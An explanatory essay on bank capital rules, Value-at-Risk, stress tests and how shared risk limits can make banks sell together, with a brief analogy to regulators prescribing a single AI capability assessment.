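# Common risk models in bank regulation, herding, and the case for or against one prescribed AI capability assessment

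## Bank capital, Value-at-Risk and stress tests

Bank capital rules are meant to ensure that a bank can take heavy losses and still pay what it owes. To write such rules, a regulator needs a way to measure risk. For some thirty years, regulators have either let banks use their own models, built to a common specification, or given every bank the same formula. Either way, regulators judge banks by a common method, and economists have argued for more than twenty years about what happens if that method is wrong or if every bank reacts to it at once. The same question arises for artificial intelligence if a regulator prescribes one way of testing whether AI models can do dangerous things. The banking argument relies on the concepts of capital, risk weights, Value-at-Risk and stress tests.

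### Capital and risk weights

A bank funds its loans and securities partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital. Capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, so it shrinks when borrowers default. Depositors lose nothing until it is gone. A bank with $5 of capital for every $100 of assets can survive at most a 5% fall in the value of those assets.

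A bank's owners keep the gains from a risky loan, while losses beyond their capital fall on depositors, deposit insurers, other banks and sometimes taxpayers. Owners left to themselves therefore tend to choose less capital than everyone else would like. A capital requirement sets a minimum share of the bank's funding that must come from its owners. These requirements have risen considerably since the crisis of 2007–09. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) reports that common equity at the large American banks the Fed tests has increased by over $1 trillion since 2009.

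Regulators weight each asset by its risk before computing a bank's ratio of capital to assets, so that a loan to the US Treasury counts for less than a riskier loan to a property developer. In the United States, the weight is 0% for Treasury securities, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026). At these weights, a bank with $100 billion of Treasuries, $200 billion of mortgages and $100 billion of corporate loans has risk-weighted assets of 0 + 100 + 100 = $200 billion. If it has $20 billion of capital, its ratio is 10%, although capital is only 5% of its total assets.

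Suppose the bank swaps $50 billion of corporate loans for Treasuries. Its capital ratio rises to 13.3%, though it has raised no new capital. The bank is that much safer only if the risk weights are right, and a long-dated Treasury bond with a weight of zero can still lose a large part of its market value when interest rates rise.

### Value-at-Risk

Fixed weights suit loans better than trading positions, which change daily and partly offset one another. Banks adopted Value-at-Risk (VaR) for trading positions in the 1990s. VaR is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period.

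If a bank holds a $1 billion position whose daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, one standard deviation is $10 million. Losses will exceed 2.326 standard deviations on 1% of days, so the one-day 99% VaR is 2.326 × $10 million, or about $23.3 million. The bank should expect a larger loss on about two or three days in a trading year.

The figure doesn't measure how far losses on those days will exceed it. It also depends on an estimate of volatility, which usually comes from recent prices. If that estimate doubles to 2%, VaR doubles to $46.5 million even though the bank has bought nothing. If this pushes VaR over a fixed limit, the bank has to sell, and so does every other bank in the same position.

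### Internal models and standardised approaches

The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose members agree on standards and write them into national law. Its 1988 accord required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, but dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standardised approach to market risk, a method set by the regulator that every bank applies in the same way. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed. According to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), a bank could calculate its capital requirement for market risk with either the standardised approach or, if its supervisor approved, an internal model.

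The rules required every internal model to compute VaR daily at the 99% level, for price moves over ten trading days, using at least one year of data. The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the previous sixty business days. Banks could convert a one-day VaR to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which assumes that one day's price change has no bearing on the next. For the $1 billion position, this gives a ten-day VaR of about $73.6 million and, if VaR has been steady, a capital charge of about $221 million, or nine and a half times the one-day VaR. To add the charge to the rest of the bank's requirement, the rules multiply it by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, which gives the equivalent of $2.76 billion of risk-weighted assets.

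Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high, and some told the Basle Committee that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee replied by listing the models' weaknesses. Market prices have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves are more common than under a normal distribution. Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. The models use end-of-day positions and so miss what happens during the day. They also simplify the pricing of options and cannot capture exceptional events. The multiplier was a rough allowance for all these weaknesses, and it was the same for every bank with a satisfactory record.

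Backtesting was supposed to supply the record, but it is a weaker check than it sounds. The bank compares its VaR with its actual gain or loss each day, and too many losses beyond VaR ("exceptions") add a "plus factor" to the multiplier. A correct 99% model should produce about two and a half exceptions in 250 trading days. If the days are independent, a model whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should will still show four or fewer exceptions in about 44% of years. A backtest over a calm year also doesn't show how the model would perform in a crisis.

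When the Committee set a one-year minimum for data, it weighed how closely banks' models would agree. A short window can produce a very low VaR after a quiet spell, while a long one responds slowly when markets change. The Committee's tests suggested that the one-year minimum could substantially reduce the differences in VaR that banks reported for the same positions. This is good from a supervisor's point of view, because banks with identical portfolios shouldn't hold very different amounts of capital, but it also makes the banks' models more alike.

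Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, partly extended the use of internal models to lending. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. Banks on the advanced version also estimate how much of the loan they would lose and how much the borrower would owe at the time. The Committee's formula uses these estimates to compute the capital needed to cover losses in all but the worst one year in a thousand. It also includes the Committee's assumption about how strongly borrowers default together, which is the same for every bank that uses the approach. For an ordinary corporate loan, on the Committee's standard assumptions of a 45% loss on default and a maturity of two and a half years, a default probability of 1% gives a risk weight of about 92%, and a probability of 0.5% gives about 70%. Halving the estimate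 therefore cuts the bank's capital for that loan by about a quarter, which gives the bank a reason to prefer the lower number.

### From VaR to expected shortfall

According to the European Commission, the Basel Committee rewrote its market risk rules because the 2008 crisis left banks with too little capital to absorb their trading losses. The new rules, adopted in January 2016 and known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, replaced VaR with expected shortfall. This is the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes, and the Committee chose the worst 2.5%. When returns are normally distributed, the change makes practically no difference. The $1 billion position, for example, has an expected shortfall of $23.4 million, almost exactly the old 99% VaR.

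The choice between Value-at-Risk (VaR) and expected shortfall matters for positions that rarely lose but lose heavily. A contract might earn a small premium on 199 days out of 200 and lose $500 million on the other. Its one-day 99% VaR would show no loss, because the bad day is rarer than one in a hundred. Expected shortfall averages over the worst 2.5% of days. The bad day makes up a fifth of those, so expected shortfall would be about $100 million. It therefore captures a risk that VaR misses, but only if the bank has included the disaster in its model, and data are scarcest for the most extreme losses.

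Adoption has been slow. In June 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* that the rules would apply from 1 January 2027, with a multiplier to soften their effect for three years, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. The Bank of England has delayed new market risk rules to 1 January 2028, according to Central Banking's *BoE delays implementing new market risk framework until 2028*.

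American regulators put forward their version in March 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), banks could still use internal models for market risk, now with expected shortfall, and with a standardised approach as a fallback. For lending, the proposal would move away from internal models. Covington's *Banking agencies propose wide ranging capital reforms* (2026) explains that the largest American banks currently compute their ratios twice, once by the standardised approach and once by "advanced approaches" that rely on internal models. The proposal would leave them with a single, largely standardised calculation, more detailed than the present standardised approach. The proposal was not yet in force at the start of December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, told Congress to expect a final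 vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

### How the Federal Reserve's stress test works

A supervisory stress test projects how a hypothetical crisis would affect each bank, whereas VaR and expected shortfall start from a probability. After the 2007–09 crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve to run such a test every year on large bank holding companies. Congress loosened the requirement in 2018, and the law now requires annual tests only for companies with at least $250 billion in assets and periodic tests for those with $100 billion to $250 billion. In 2026 the test covered 32 banks.

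The Fed begins its stress test by writing a scenario. Its staff choose a path for unemployment and then set other economic variables to fit. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Banks with large trading operations also face a "global market shock", a sudden change in market prices whose losses are all counted in the first quarter. Some of the most interconnected banks must also assume that their largest trading counterparty defaults.

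The Federal Reserve then feeds the scenario and the data that banks report about their business into twenty-one component models, which it sorts into four groups. Credit risk models project losses on loans. Market risk models cover trading positions, securities and other assets that banks carry at market value. Net revenue models project income and expenses, including losses from operational failures such as fraud. Aggregation models combine these projections, account for taxes and deductions, and calculate the capital ratio. Many of the component models are regressions, which estimate a relationship from historical data, such as the one between unemployment and loan losses, and apply it to the scenario. Others use a fixed number. For certain loans carried at market value, the Federal Reserve assumed in 2026 that a default would cost the lender 50% of its exposure, regardless of which bank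 had made the loan.

The models project each bank's finances over nine quarters. The Fed assumes that the bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so that no bank can pass by cutting its lending, or "shrink to health". As a side effect, the projection leaves out fire sales, because prices follow the scenario and banks' selling doesn't push them down further.

Since 2020 the stress test result has determined part of the capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The Fed takes the drop from the bank's starting capital ratio to its lowest projected ratio, adds four quarters of planned dividends, and applies a floor of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% at its lowest point and plans dividends worth 0.5% has a buffer of 3.5%. This is added to a fixed minimum of 4.5% and, for the eight most systemically important banks, a surcharge. For a bank with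 $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point requires $2 billion of capital, so the bank has a strong incentive to care how the twenty-one models treat its business.

The Fed wants these models to be independent of the banks' own projections, comparable across banks and reasonably simple, and it concedes that they therefore miss features peculiar to each bank. Anything the models omit is omitted for every bank, and the Levy Economics Institute describes a possible example. The projected fall in capital shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026, mainly because higher interest rates raised projected revenue. Yet the same high rates reduce the market value of fixed-rate bonds and loans, and much of that loss doesn't affect the capital ratio until a bank has to sell. The scenario also has rates falling in the recession, so the test doesn't cover a slump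 in which they stay high. Such a slump may be unlikely, but if the criticism is right, the same error affects all 32 results. As a partial safeguard, the larger banks must also run the scenario through their own models, though only the Fed's result sets the buffer.

The 2026 stress test result was the mildest since 2020, and the Fed left every capital buffer unchanged (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). It was still considering changes to the test after inviting public comment on its models. For years it had largely withheld the models' details, partly to stop banks from copying and gaming them. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its reforms. It will now invite public comment on scenarios and material model changes every year, and from 2028 it will set each buffer from the average of two tests. For banks with large trading books,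 it will run two market shocks a year and use the more damaging one (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

### AI capability assessments

A capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do specified dangerous things, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers might place the model in a simulated company network, give it tools and several attempts, and record how far it gets. Developers do much of this testing on their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR also run tests, and their methods differ. The results can affect whether a developer releases a model and with what safeguards, much as measured risk affects how much capital a bank must hold. In both cases, the party being tested has a stake in the result, and the testers can find only what their method can detect. A regulator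 that prescribed one assessment for every developer could compare the results, as the Fed does with its stress test, but would have to worry about what that assessment missed.

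## How a shared risk limit makes banks sell together

A bank that sets a limit on its Value-at-Risk (VaR) has in effect decided in advance to sell when markets become volatile, because a higher volatility estimate raises VaR and the quickest way to get back under the limit is to reduce the position. This is sensible for one bank, but it becomes a problem when many banks own the same asset and hit their limits at about the same time. Their selling pushes the price down, which raises the volatility estimate again and leads to more selling.

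Suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same asset. As before, daily volatility is 1% and the one-day 99% VaR is $23.3 million, and each bank has set its limit at exactly that figure. Over the next ten trading days, the price moves about 1.9% up or down each day and ends roughly where it began. Each bank estimates volatility with a common method that gives the latest day 6% of the total weight and each earlier day 6% less weight than the day after it. The estimate rises from 1% to 1.5%, and VaR on the unchanged position rises to $34.9 million.

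Each bank has to cut its holding to $1 billion × 1%/1.5%, or about $667 million, to get back to $23.3 million. Each sells $333 million, and together they sell $3.3 billion. The effect on the price depends on who is willing to buy. If every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the price falls 3.3%, even though the asset's underlying value hasn't changed.

The next volatility estimate includes that fall and comes out at 1.67%, so the limit now allows each bank to hold $600 million. The price fall has already reduced each bank's holding to $644 million, so each sells another $45 million and the price drops a further 0.45%. The selling then stops because such a small move lowers the estimate again. In a thinner market, where $1 billion of sales moves the price by 3%, the price falls 10% in the first round and another 7.5% in the second. The total fall is about 17%, more than four times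 the fall in the deeper market.

If five of the ten banks instead estimate volatility as a plain average over the past 250 trading days, ten rough days raise their estimate only to 1.05%. Those five sell $50 million each, while the other five still sell $333 million each. Total sales are $1.9 billion instead of $3.3 billion, the price falls 1.9%, and there is no second round of selling.

This diversity lets slow banks take more risk than their limit allows. If the turbulence lasts, true volatility is now 1.9% a day, and a slow bank with $950 million of the asset has a true VaR of about $43 million, nearly twice its limit. The bank steadies the market because it underestimates its own risk. Part of the benefit is also only a delay in selling, since both groups of banks would hold about $520 million after a year of such trading. But the slow banks would have spread their sales over the whole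 year, which gives buyers time to appear.

A loop that runs within days has to work mainly through the limits that banks set for their traders, because capital requirements change too slowly. The market risk charge of the 1990s normally followed a sixty-day average of VaR. If VaR jumped by half overnight, the charge would rise by less than 1% the next day and by about 17% after twenty trading days. The charge also had to be based on at least one year of data, which excluded the quick estimator in the example. Regulators still contributed to such loops, because they told banks in the 1996 rules to link their trading limits to their risk models.

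### The warnings of 1999 to 2001

Many banks in the 1990s set a ceiling on their VaR, which they called a limit on "daily earnings at risk". Persaud (2000), in *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*, argued that these limits were dangerous when combined with banks' older habit of buying what other banks were buying. Persaud, who worked at the American bank State Street, gave several reasons for this habit. Copying others is a good way to exploit what they know. Employers also judge bankers by relative performance, and a banker who is wrong alone is more likely to be fired than one who is wrong along with others.

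Banks therefore hold similar positions when trouble arrives. In Persaud's example, a group of banks has bought both Korean property and British technology shares, which have few fundamental connections. Bad news about the technology shares pushes the most exposed banks over their limits, and they sell both assets. Volatility rises in both markets, and so does the correlation between them. This increases VaR at banks with smaller holdings, and they begin to sell too. Persaud did not object to the limit itself, because if only one or two banks used it, they would manage their own risk well and slightly help to support the system.

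For evidence, Persaud counted currency crashes, defined as a 10% fall in the real exchange rate over three months. There were 78 across 72 countries after September 1992, and 70% occurred within three years. They spread more between countries that shared investors than between countries that traded with each other. This is decent evidence that common investors carry a crisis from one country to the next, but weak evidence that risk limits are the cause, because lenders who panicked would have produced the same pattern and Persaud had no comparison group of investors without limits.

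A year earlier, *Risk Management with Interdependent Choice* (Morris and Shin, 1999), reprinted in the *Financial Stability Review* (Bank of England, 1999), had traced the problem to how risk models treat uncertainty. A standard risk model treats the market like a roulette wheel, whose outcome doesn't depend on how the players bet. Morris and Shin thought a crisis was more like poker, because each trader's result depends on what the others do.

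They illustrated this with a simple equation. Let the next price be θ − λs, where θ is the fundamentals, s is the share of traders who sell, and λ measures how strongly selling moves the price. Each trader has a slightly different estimate of θ and sells if it is below some cut-off. When the estimates are close together, nearly all traders are on the same side of the cut-off. With λ equal to 10, the price stays near θ if fundamentals are slightly above the cut-off, and falls to about 10 below θ if they are slightly below it. Moderate falls become rare, since either almost nobody sells or almost everybody does. While θ stays well above the cut-off, daily prices look as if trading did not affect them, just as bets do not affect a roulette wheel, so a bank that tests its model in calm markets gets no warning of the large falls.

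A better model would only partly help. Morris and Shin compared a trader who joins a crowded trade to a driver who joins a congested road. The driver may know all about congestion and still not bear the delay they cause others. More accurate information could even make the break sharper by bringing traders' estimates closer together, though Morris and Shin found its overall effect ambiguous.

The third warning was about who would buy what the banks sell. It came from Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, their reply to the Basel Committee's request for comments on its new capital rules. They objected that banks forecast volatility as if it were independent of their own trading, which in fact helps to produce it. This hardly matters in calm markets, because traders differ and their actions roughly cancel out, but in a crisis traders with similar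 models may all do the same thing.

Daníelsson and colleagues argued that when cautious banks sell in a falling market, a VaR rule stops bolder institutions that would otherwise buy, because they are near their own limits. In the simulations the response drew on, VaR regulation lowered prices and liquidity, made reactions to shocks larger and longer, and caused some markets to break down that would otherwise have kept working. The researchers said this was an argument against using VaR for regulation, and that the harm banks do to one another is itself a reason to regulate them.

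The case against the limits is weaker than it may sound, however. Zigrand and Danielsson, in *What happens when you regulate risk*, found that regulatory risk constraints make one form of systemic crisis less likely but also make prices more volatile, reduce liquidity and lead to larger price falls. A supervisor might reasonably accept that trade-off. Some investors not bound by the rules may also be willing to buy. Capon (2001) interviewed fund managers who planned to buy when banks were forced to sell, including one at the bond investor Pimco who cited the firm's longer time horizon. Capon noted that hedge funds were less dependable buyers because they borrow from investment banks, which are unlikely to lend for a trade that their own risk managers are cutting back.

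### A binding limit acts like risk aversion

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2009), in *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk*, turned the argument into a model that they could solve exactly. The banks in it are risk-neutral. They care only about expected return, and would happily borrow without end to buy an asset that pays more than the interest rate. What stops them is a VaR constraint: a fixed multiple α of the standard deviation of a bank's returns must not exceed its capital V. With one risky asset of volatility σ, a bank that holds D dollars of it must keep ασD at or below V. It therefore buys up to

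D = V/(ασ).

As long as the asset's expected return exceeds the interest rate, a bank at its risk limit holds the same amount whether the asset is slightly or extremely cheap. If volatility doubles, the bank sells half of its holding.

An ordinary risk-averse investor would hold V(μ − r)/(Aσ²), where μ − r is the expected return above the interest rate and A is the investor's degree of risk aversion. Setting this equal to the bank's holding gives

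A = α(μ − r)/σ.

Someone who saw only the bank's trades would infer that it had risk aversion A. After a crash, the expected return per unit of risk rises. An investor without a risk limit would then buy more, but the bank's limit prevents it from doing so, which makes it look more risk-averse. Newspapers report that investors have become more fearful, although in the model nobody's preferences have changed.

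The model also has passive investors, who buy more as the price falls. Their demand determines how far the banks' sales move the price. The banks trade on their forecast of volatility, and their trading affects actual volatility. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand solved for the case in which the forecast is correct.

Banks that share a risk limit make the market calmer when they have plenty of capital, because they can absorb shocks, but they make it more volatile once losses have reduced that capital. With the parameters in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013), volatility would be 40% a year without banks. The formula gives about 13% when the banks' capital is 19, in the model's units, and about 59% when it has shrunk to 4. After such losses, assets with unrelated fundamentals also begin to fall together because the same constrained banks own them, much as in Persaud's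 story of Korean property and British technology shares.

In this model, the amplification happens even though every bank forecasts volatility correctly. Selling under a shared limit is therefore a separate problem from a shared blind spot, and more accurate risk models wouldn't remove it. But the model adds all the banks' capital together and treats them as one large trader, so it can't show how much using different risk models would help. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand also acknowledged that it leaves out history, such as the risks that build up over a long calm period.

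In later theory, the effect doesn't always occur. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, a discussion paper from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, applies a VaR rule to bank lending. When more firms default than expected, the rule can make banks lend less, which lowers investment and deepens the downturn. Under certain circumstances, though, it softens the effect of defaults on banks' balance sheets.

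### Leverage at eight Wall Street firms

If banks keep VaR in line with their capital, their leverage should fall whenever measured risk rises. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, checked this for five American investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns) and the three American commercial banks with the largest trading operations (JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America). They took each firm's published VaR, converted 95% figures to 99% by assuming normal returns, and divided by total assets to get "unit VaR", the measured risk per dollar of assets. They defined leverage as total assets divided by book equity. A firm that keeps its equity equal to its VaR has leverage of one divided by unit VaR, so if unit VaR doubles, leverage should halve.

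Unit VaR stayed in a narrow band between 2001 and early 2007, then rose by more than five of its pre-crisis standard deviations in the crisis. As the theory predicts, average leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, while the ratio of VaR to equity barely changed. Adrian and Shin also found that, across the wider American broker-dealer sector between 1990 and 2012, changes in debt matched changes in assets almost dollar for dollar while equity hardly moved, so these firms reduced leverage by shrinking their assets and debt.

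The regressions fit the theory less closely. They cover only the five investment banks, with 185 observations, and estimate how the logarithm of leverage varies with the logarithm of unit VaR. The theory predicts a coefficient of −1, but the estimates range from −0.38 to −0.48. With those coefficients, a 50% rise in measured risk would lead each of the ten banks in the earlier example to cut its position by 14% to 18%, not 33%. Their combined sales would be $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion instead of $3.3 billion. During the crisis, from the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009, the relationship across all eight firms was close to one for one. A plausible explanation is that banks stay below their risk limits in ordinary times and reach them in a crisis.

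The study doesn't establish that VaR limits caused the selling. Total assets are the numerator of leverage and the denominator of unit VaR, so a firm that shrinks for any reason will tend to show lower leverage and higher unit VaR. The firms had already done much of their deleveraging by the time unit VaR peaked in June 2009. That peak came about six months after the peak in the volatility implied by option prices, because VaR estimates look back over past data. Changes in leverage were also more closely correlated with changes in the cost of insuring the firms' debt (−0.52) than with changes in unit VaR (−0.33), which suggests that worried creditors played a large part.

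Adrian and Shin's own explanation relies on lenders, and their theoretical model has no regulator. A bank can switch to worse, riskier assets at its lenders' expense, so the lenders cap how much it can borrow. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme losses, the cap keeps the bank's probability of failure constant, which amounts to a VaR rule. If this is right, banks would cut back in a crisis even if no regulator required a VaR limit.

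### Common models, common positions and lenders

The ten banks in the example shared both an estimator and an asset. Suppose instead that they all use the quick estimator but each holds a different, unrelated asset. Ten rough days in one market then make one bank sell $333 million, and the price there falls by 0.3%. When the banks held the same asset and half of them used a slower estimator, the price fell by 1.9%. In this example, the common position contributes more to the price fall than the common model does. The two aren't fully independent, because banks whose models all rate an asset as low-risk each have a reason to buy it. In practice, approved models gave banks quite different VaR figures for the same portfolio, so a fully shared estimator is an extreme case.

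A leverage limit can force similar sales without any risk model. Suppose each bank funds its $1 billion of assets with $100 million of capital and $900 million of debt, and its maximum leverage is ten. A 3.3% fall in the price costs it $33 million, leaving $967 million of assets and $67 million of capital. Its leverage is now about 14.5, and it must sell about $300 million of assets to get back to ten. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand point out that a capital rule based on plain leverage doesn't add to the boom and bust the way a risk-based rule does. This is true of the response to volatility, since the leverage limit doesn't tighten when volatility rises, but a bank at its limit still has to sell after a loss.

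Lenders can set off the same process. A hedge fund with $50 million of its own money can hold a $1 billion position if lenders ask for a 5% margin. If they raise the margin to 10%, the fund has to sell half the position, even if the price hasn't moved and its managers think the position is safe. The lenders may well have used VaR to choose the margin, in which case many borrowers' trades depend on a few lenders' models. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a derivatives trade, also ask for more collateral as prices move.

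VaR limits are hard to identify as a cause because falling prices and shrinking balance sheets fit all of these explanations. Better evidence would be that institutions with VaR limits sold more than otherwise similar institutions without them, or sold just as their limits began to bind.

### From the yen in 1998 to March 2020

By the summer of 1998, hedge funds, investment banks' trading desks and some companies had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. Most people expected the yen to keep falling. Russia defaulted in August, and for some weeks the dollar slipped in a fairly orderly way. Then, on 7 and 8 October, it dropped from 131 yen to 112 before recovering to 119. Morris and Shin attributed this to many investors trying to leave the same trade. Their explanation is supported by the dollar's loss that week of roughly 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark.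 The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 1999) reported that "massive deleveraging" had added to price swings in many markets that quarter and helped to dry up liquidity.

Common positions and borrowed money account for most of this. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically at a preset price, and banks' hedging of options also added to the dollar's fall. Bank capital rules were a minor factor at most. The Basel market risk rules had come into effect only on 1 January 1998, and traders had taken many of the positions earlier. Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that came closest to bringing down others with it, was outside the rules, but according to a report published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), regulated firms supplied the credit behind its leverage.

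The Basel Committee's *Performance of Models-Based Capital Charges for Market Risk* (1999) examined how the new capital charges had held up at over 40 banks in nine countries in the second half of 1998. No bank lost more over any ten-day period than its capital charge at the start of that period. Almost half had no day on which losses exceeded VaR, and only three had five or more such days. These results support the multiplier of three, at least over six months. But the survey only tested whether each bank had enough capital for its own losses. It did not test whether the banks' selling had made those losses larger.

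One detail in the Basel Committee's survey does fit the loop. Banks that normally updated their models monthly or quarterly did so more often in late 1998, particularly after large market moves. Updating more often was prudent for each bank, but it also made their volatility estimates rise sooner and closer together, as if the slow banks in the example had switched to the fast estimator mid-crisis.

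The fall in Japanese government bonds in the summer of 2003 is a better case for VaR limits as a cause. GlobalCapital's *The Impact Of Risk Management On The Recent Market Volatility* reports that most Japanese deposit-taking institutions were thought to rely on VaR as their main measure of risk, and that higher volatility could force them to sell if a rigid policy required them to trade whenever VaR passed its limit. These institutions held similar bonds and used similar limits in one national market, so the example of the ten banks applies more directly here than to the yen. However, the article is a market commentary and doesn't measure how much of the selling the limits caused.

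The same pattern can occur without bank capital rules, as it did in August 2007. From 7 to 9 August, many hedge funds that traded American shares by statistical rules lost heavily, although the overall stock market moved much less. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple version of such a strategy, which lost about 7% over those three days and regained most of that on 10 August. They suggested that a hurried sale of one large portfolio, perhaps to raise cash for losses elsewhere, moved prices against every fund with similar holdings and led others to cut their positions too. The quick rebound supports this, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. The funds used similar models to choose shares, but no regulator had given them those models or a common VaR limit.

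In the same quarter, UBS had 16 exceptions to its 99% VaR, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. A correct model produces two or three a year. Credit Suisse had seven that quarter. Exceptions add to the loop because they raise the plus factor, which can take the multiplier from three to as much as four. If average VaR rises by half and the multiplier goes to four, the charge doubles.

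Supervisors acted on this danger in March and April 2020, when the pandemic caused sharp price moves and a burst of exceptions. The Bank of England let banks offset a higher multiplier by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models missed. The European Central Bank temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that supervisors set, so that banks could keep making markets. Both evidently thought the VaR-based charge might push banks to pull back at the worst time. The episode is a poor test of that concern because nobody can observe what the banks would have done without the relief.

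Other pressures also contributed to the selling that month. Bond funds needed cash to repay investors, foreign central banks sold US Treasury securities, and hedge funds with heavily leveraged Treasury trades faced margin calls. None of these sellers was subject to a bank's VaR-based capital requirement. American regulators did relax a rule that limited banks' capacity to buy Treasuries, but it was a leverage ratio, which does not depend on how risky the assets are. The Federal Reserve steadied the market by buying more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about a month. It had no VaR limit, so it was the sort of buyer that Daníelsson and colleagues had feared would be missing.

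### What the later Basel rules change

After the 2007–09 crisis, the Basel Committee weakened the link between current volatility and capital. Its first revision, agreed in 2009, added a second charge based on "stressed VaR", which applies price moves from a year of severe losses to the bank's current portfolio. Suppose volatility was 3% in the stress year and is 1% now, and both charges have the same multiplier. If current volatility rises to 1.5%, the two volatilities add up to 4.5% instead of 4%, so the total charge eventually rises by 12.5%, whereas the old charge alone would have risen by 50%.

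The newer rules, based on expected shortfall, go further and set the level of the charge from a stress period alone, so a rise in current volatility barely changes the charge for a given portfolio. But banks have to hold the higher amount in calm years too, which makes trading more expensive for them and may leave more of it to hedge funds. Under current timetables, large banks in Europe, Britain and the United States do not yet have this protection.

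The newer rules also assign each type of risk a liquidity horizon of between ten and 120 days, a rough estimate of how long a bank would need to sell or hedge the position in a stressed market. If price changes are independent from day to day, a 60-day horizon multiplies a ten-day loss by the square root of six, or about 2.4. Longer horizons discourage banks from building up large holdings that are hard to sell, so banks should have less to unload in a crisis. But they don't give a bank more time to sell once the crisis has started, because they only affect the calculation of capital.

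Some of the old triggers remain, including the multiplier that rises with exceptions. A trading desk with too many exceptions also loses permission to use its internal model and must move to the standardised approach, which can suddenly raise its capital requirement. Exceptions come in clusters, so many desks could fail this test in the same few weeks. Banks can also still set their traders' limits by current volatility, and Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand expected them to do so whatever happened to the capital rules.

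## How alike banks' approved models were

The warnings of 1999 to 2001 assumed that approved models would give banks similar signals at the same time. Later tests show that the models differed a good deal, but less in how quickly they responded, which matters most for herding. Some of the difference came from banks that were short of capital and wanted low risk estimates, and that kind of diversity does little to make the system safer.

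### What approval fixed and what it left open

The 1996 rules set the confidence level, the ten-day horizon and a minimum of one year's data, but let each bank choose its type of model. In a historical simulation, the bank applies each daily price move of the past year to its current portfolio, ranks the 250 or so results and takes roughly the third-worst loss. A parametric model multiplies an estimated standard deviation by a constant, as in the earlier calculations. A Monte Carlo model draws thousands of random price moves from an estimated distribution. Banks could also use more than a year of data, give recent days extra weight, and choose which of several thousand prices and interest rates to model in full and which to approximate.

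The restriction on data mattered most for herding because it limited how fast a model could react. If a model gives each day λ times the weight of the day after it, the average age of its data is 1/(1 − λ) days. The quick estimator in the example of the ten banks had λ = 0.94, so its data were 17 days old on average. Jorion (2002), in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, points out that the Basel rules required an average age of at least half a year, or 125 trading days, and so a λ of at least 0.992.

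In that example, ten rough days raised VaR by 50% under the quick estimator and by 5% under the plain 250-day average. Under the fastest estimator the rules allowed, they raise it by 10%. VaR from a historical simulation may not change at all, because it is set by the third-worst day of the year. In a quiet year that day's loss is about 2.3%, and ten moves of 1.9% are too small to displace it.

Approved models were therefore all slow to react, but their risk estimates could still move at different times. The estimate from a historical simulation does not respond to moderate turbulence, jumps when a few extreme losses enter the data window, and drops a year later when those losses leave it. The estimate from a weighted model rises earlier and then declines smoothly.

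Backtests did little to make banks' VaR levels more alike. Supervisors raised a bank's capital multiplier if its losses exceeded VaR too often but did nothing if they exceeded it too rarely, so a bank could overstate its risk by a wide margin and still pass.

### Six American banks in the crisis of 1998

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) provided the first direct evidence on the models banks actually used. It covers the daily trading results and VaR figures of six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000.

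The banks' VaR figures did not rise and fall together, as they should have if the banks had had similar models and similar positions. The correlation between two banks' VaR was negative about as often as it was positive, even in August to October 1998, when Russia's default had shaken markets. One bank's VaR drifted down over the period while another's drifted up.

The VaR levels were also far apart. At four of the six banks, the average VaR was from 1.6 to more than three times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. Part of the excess arose because some banks computed VaR separately for risks such as currencies and interest rates and then added the figures, which assumes that the worst days for each always coincide.

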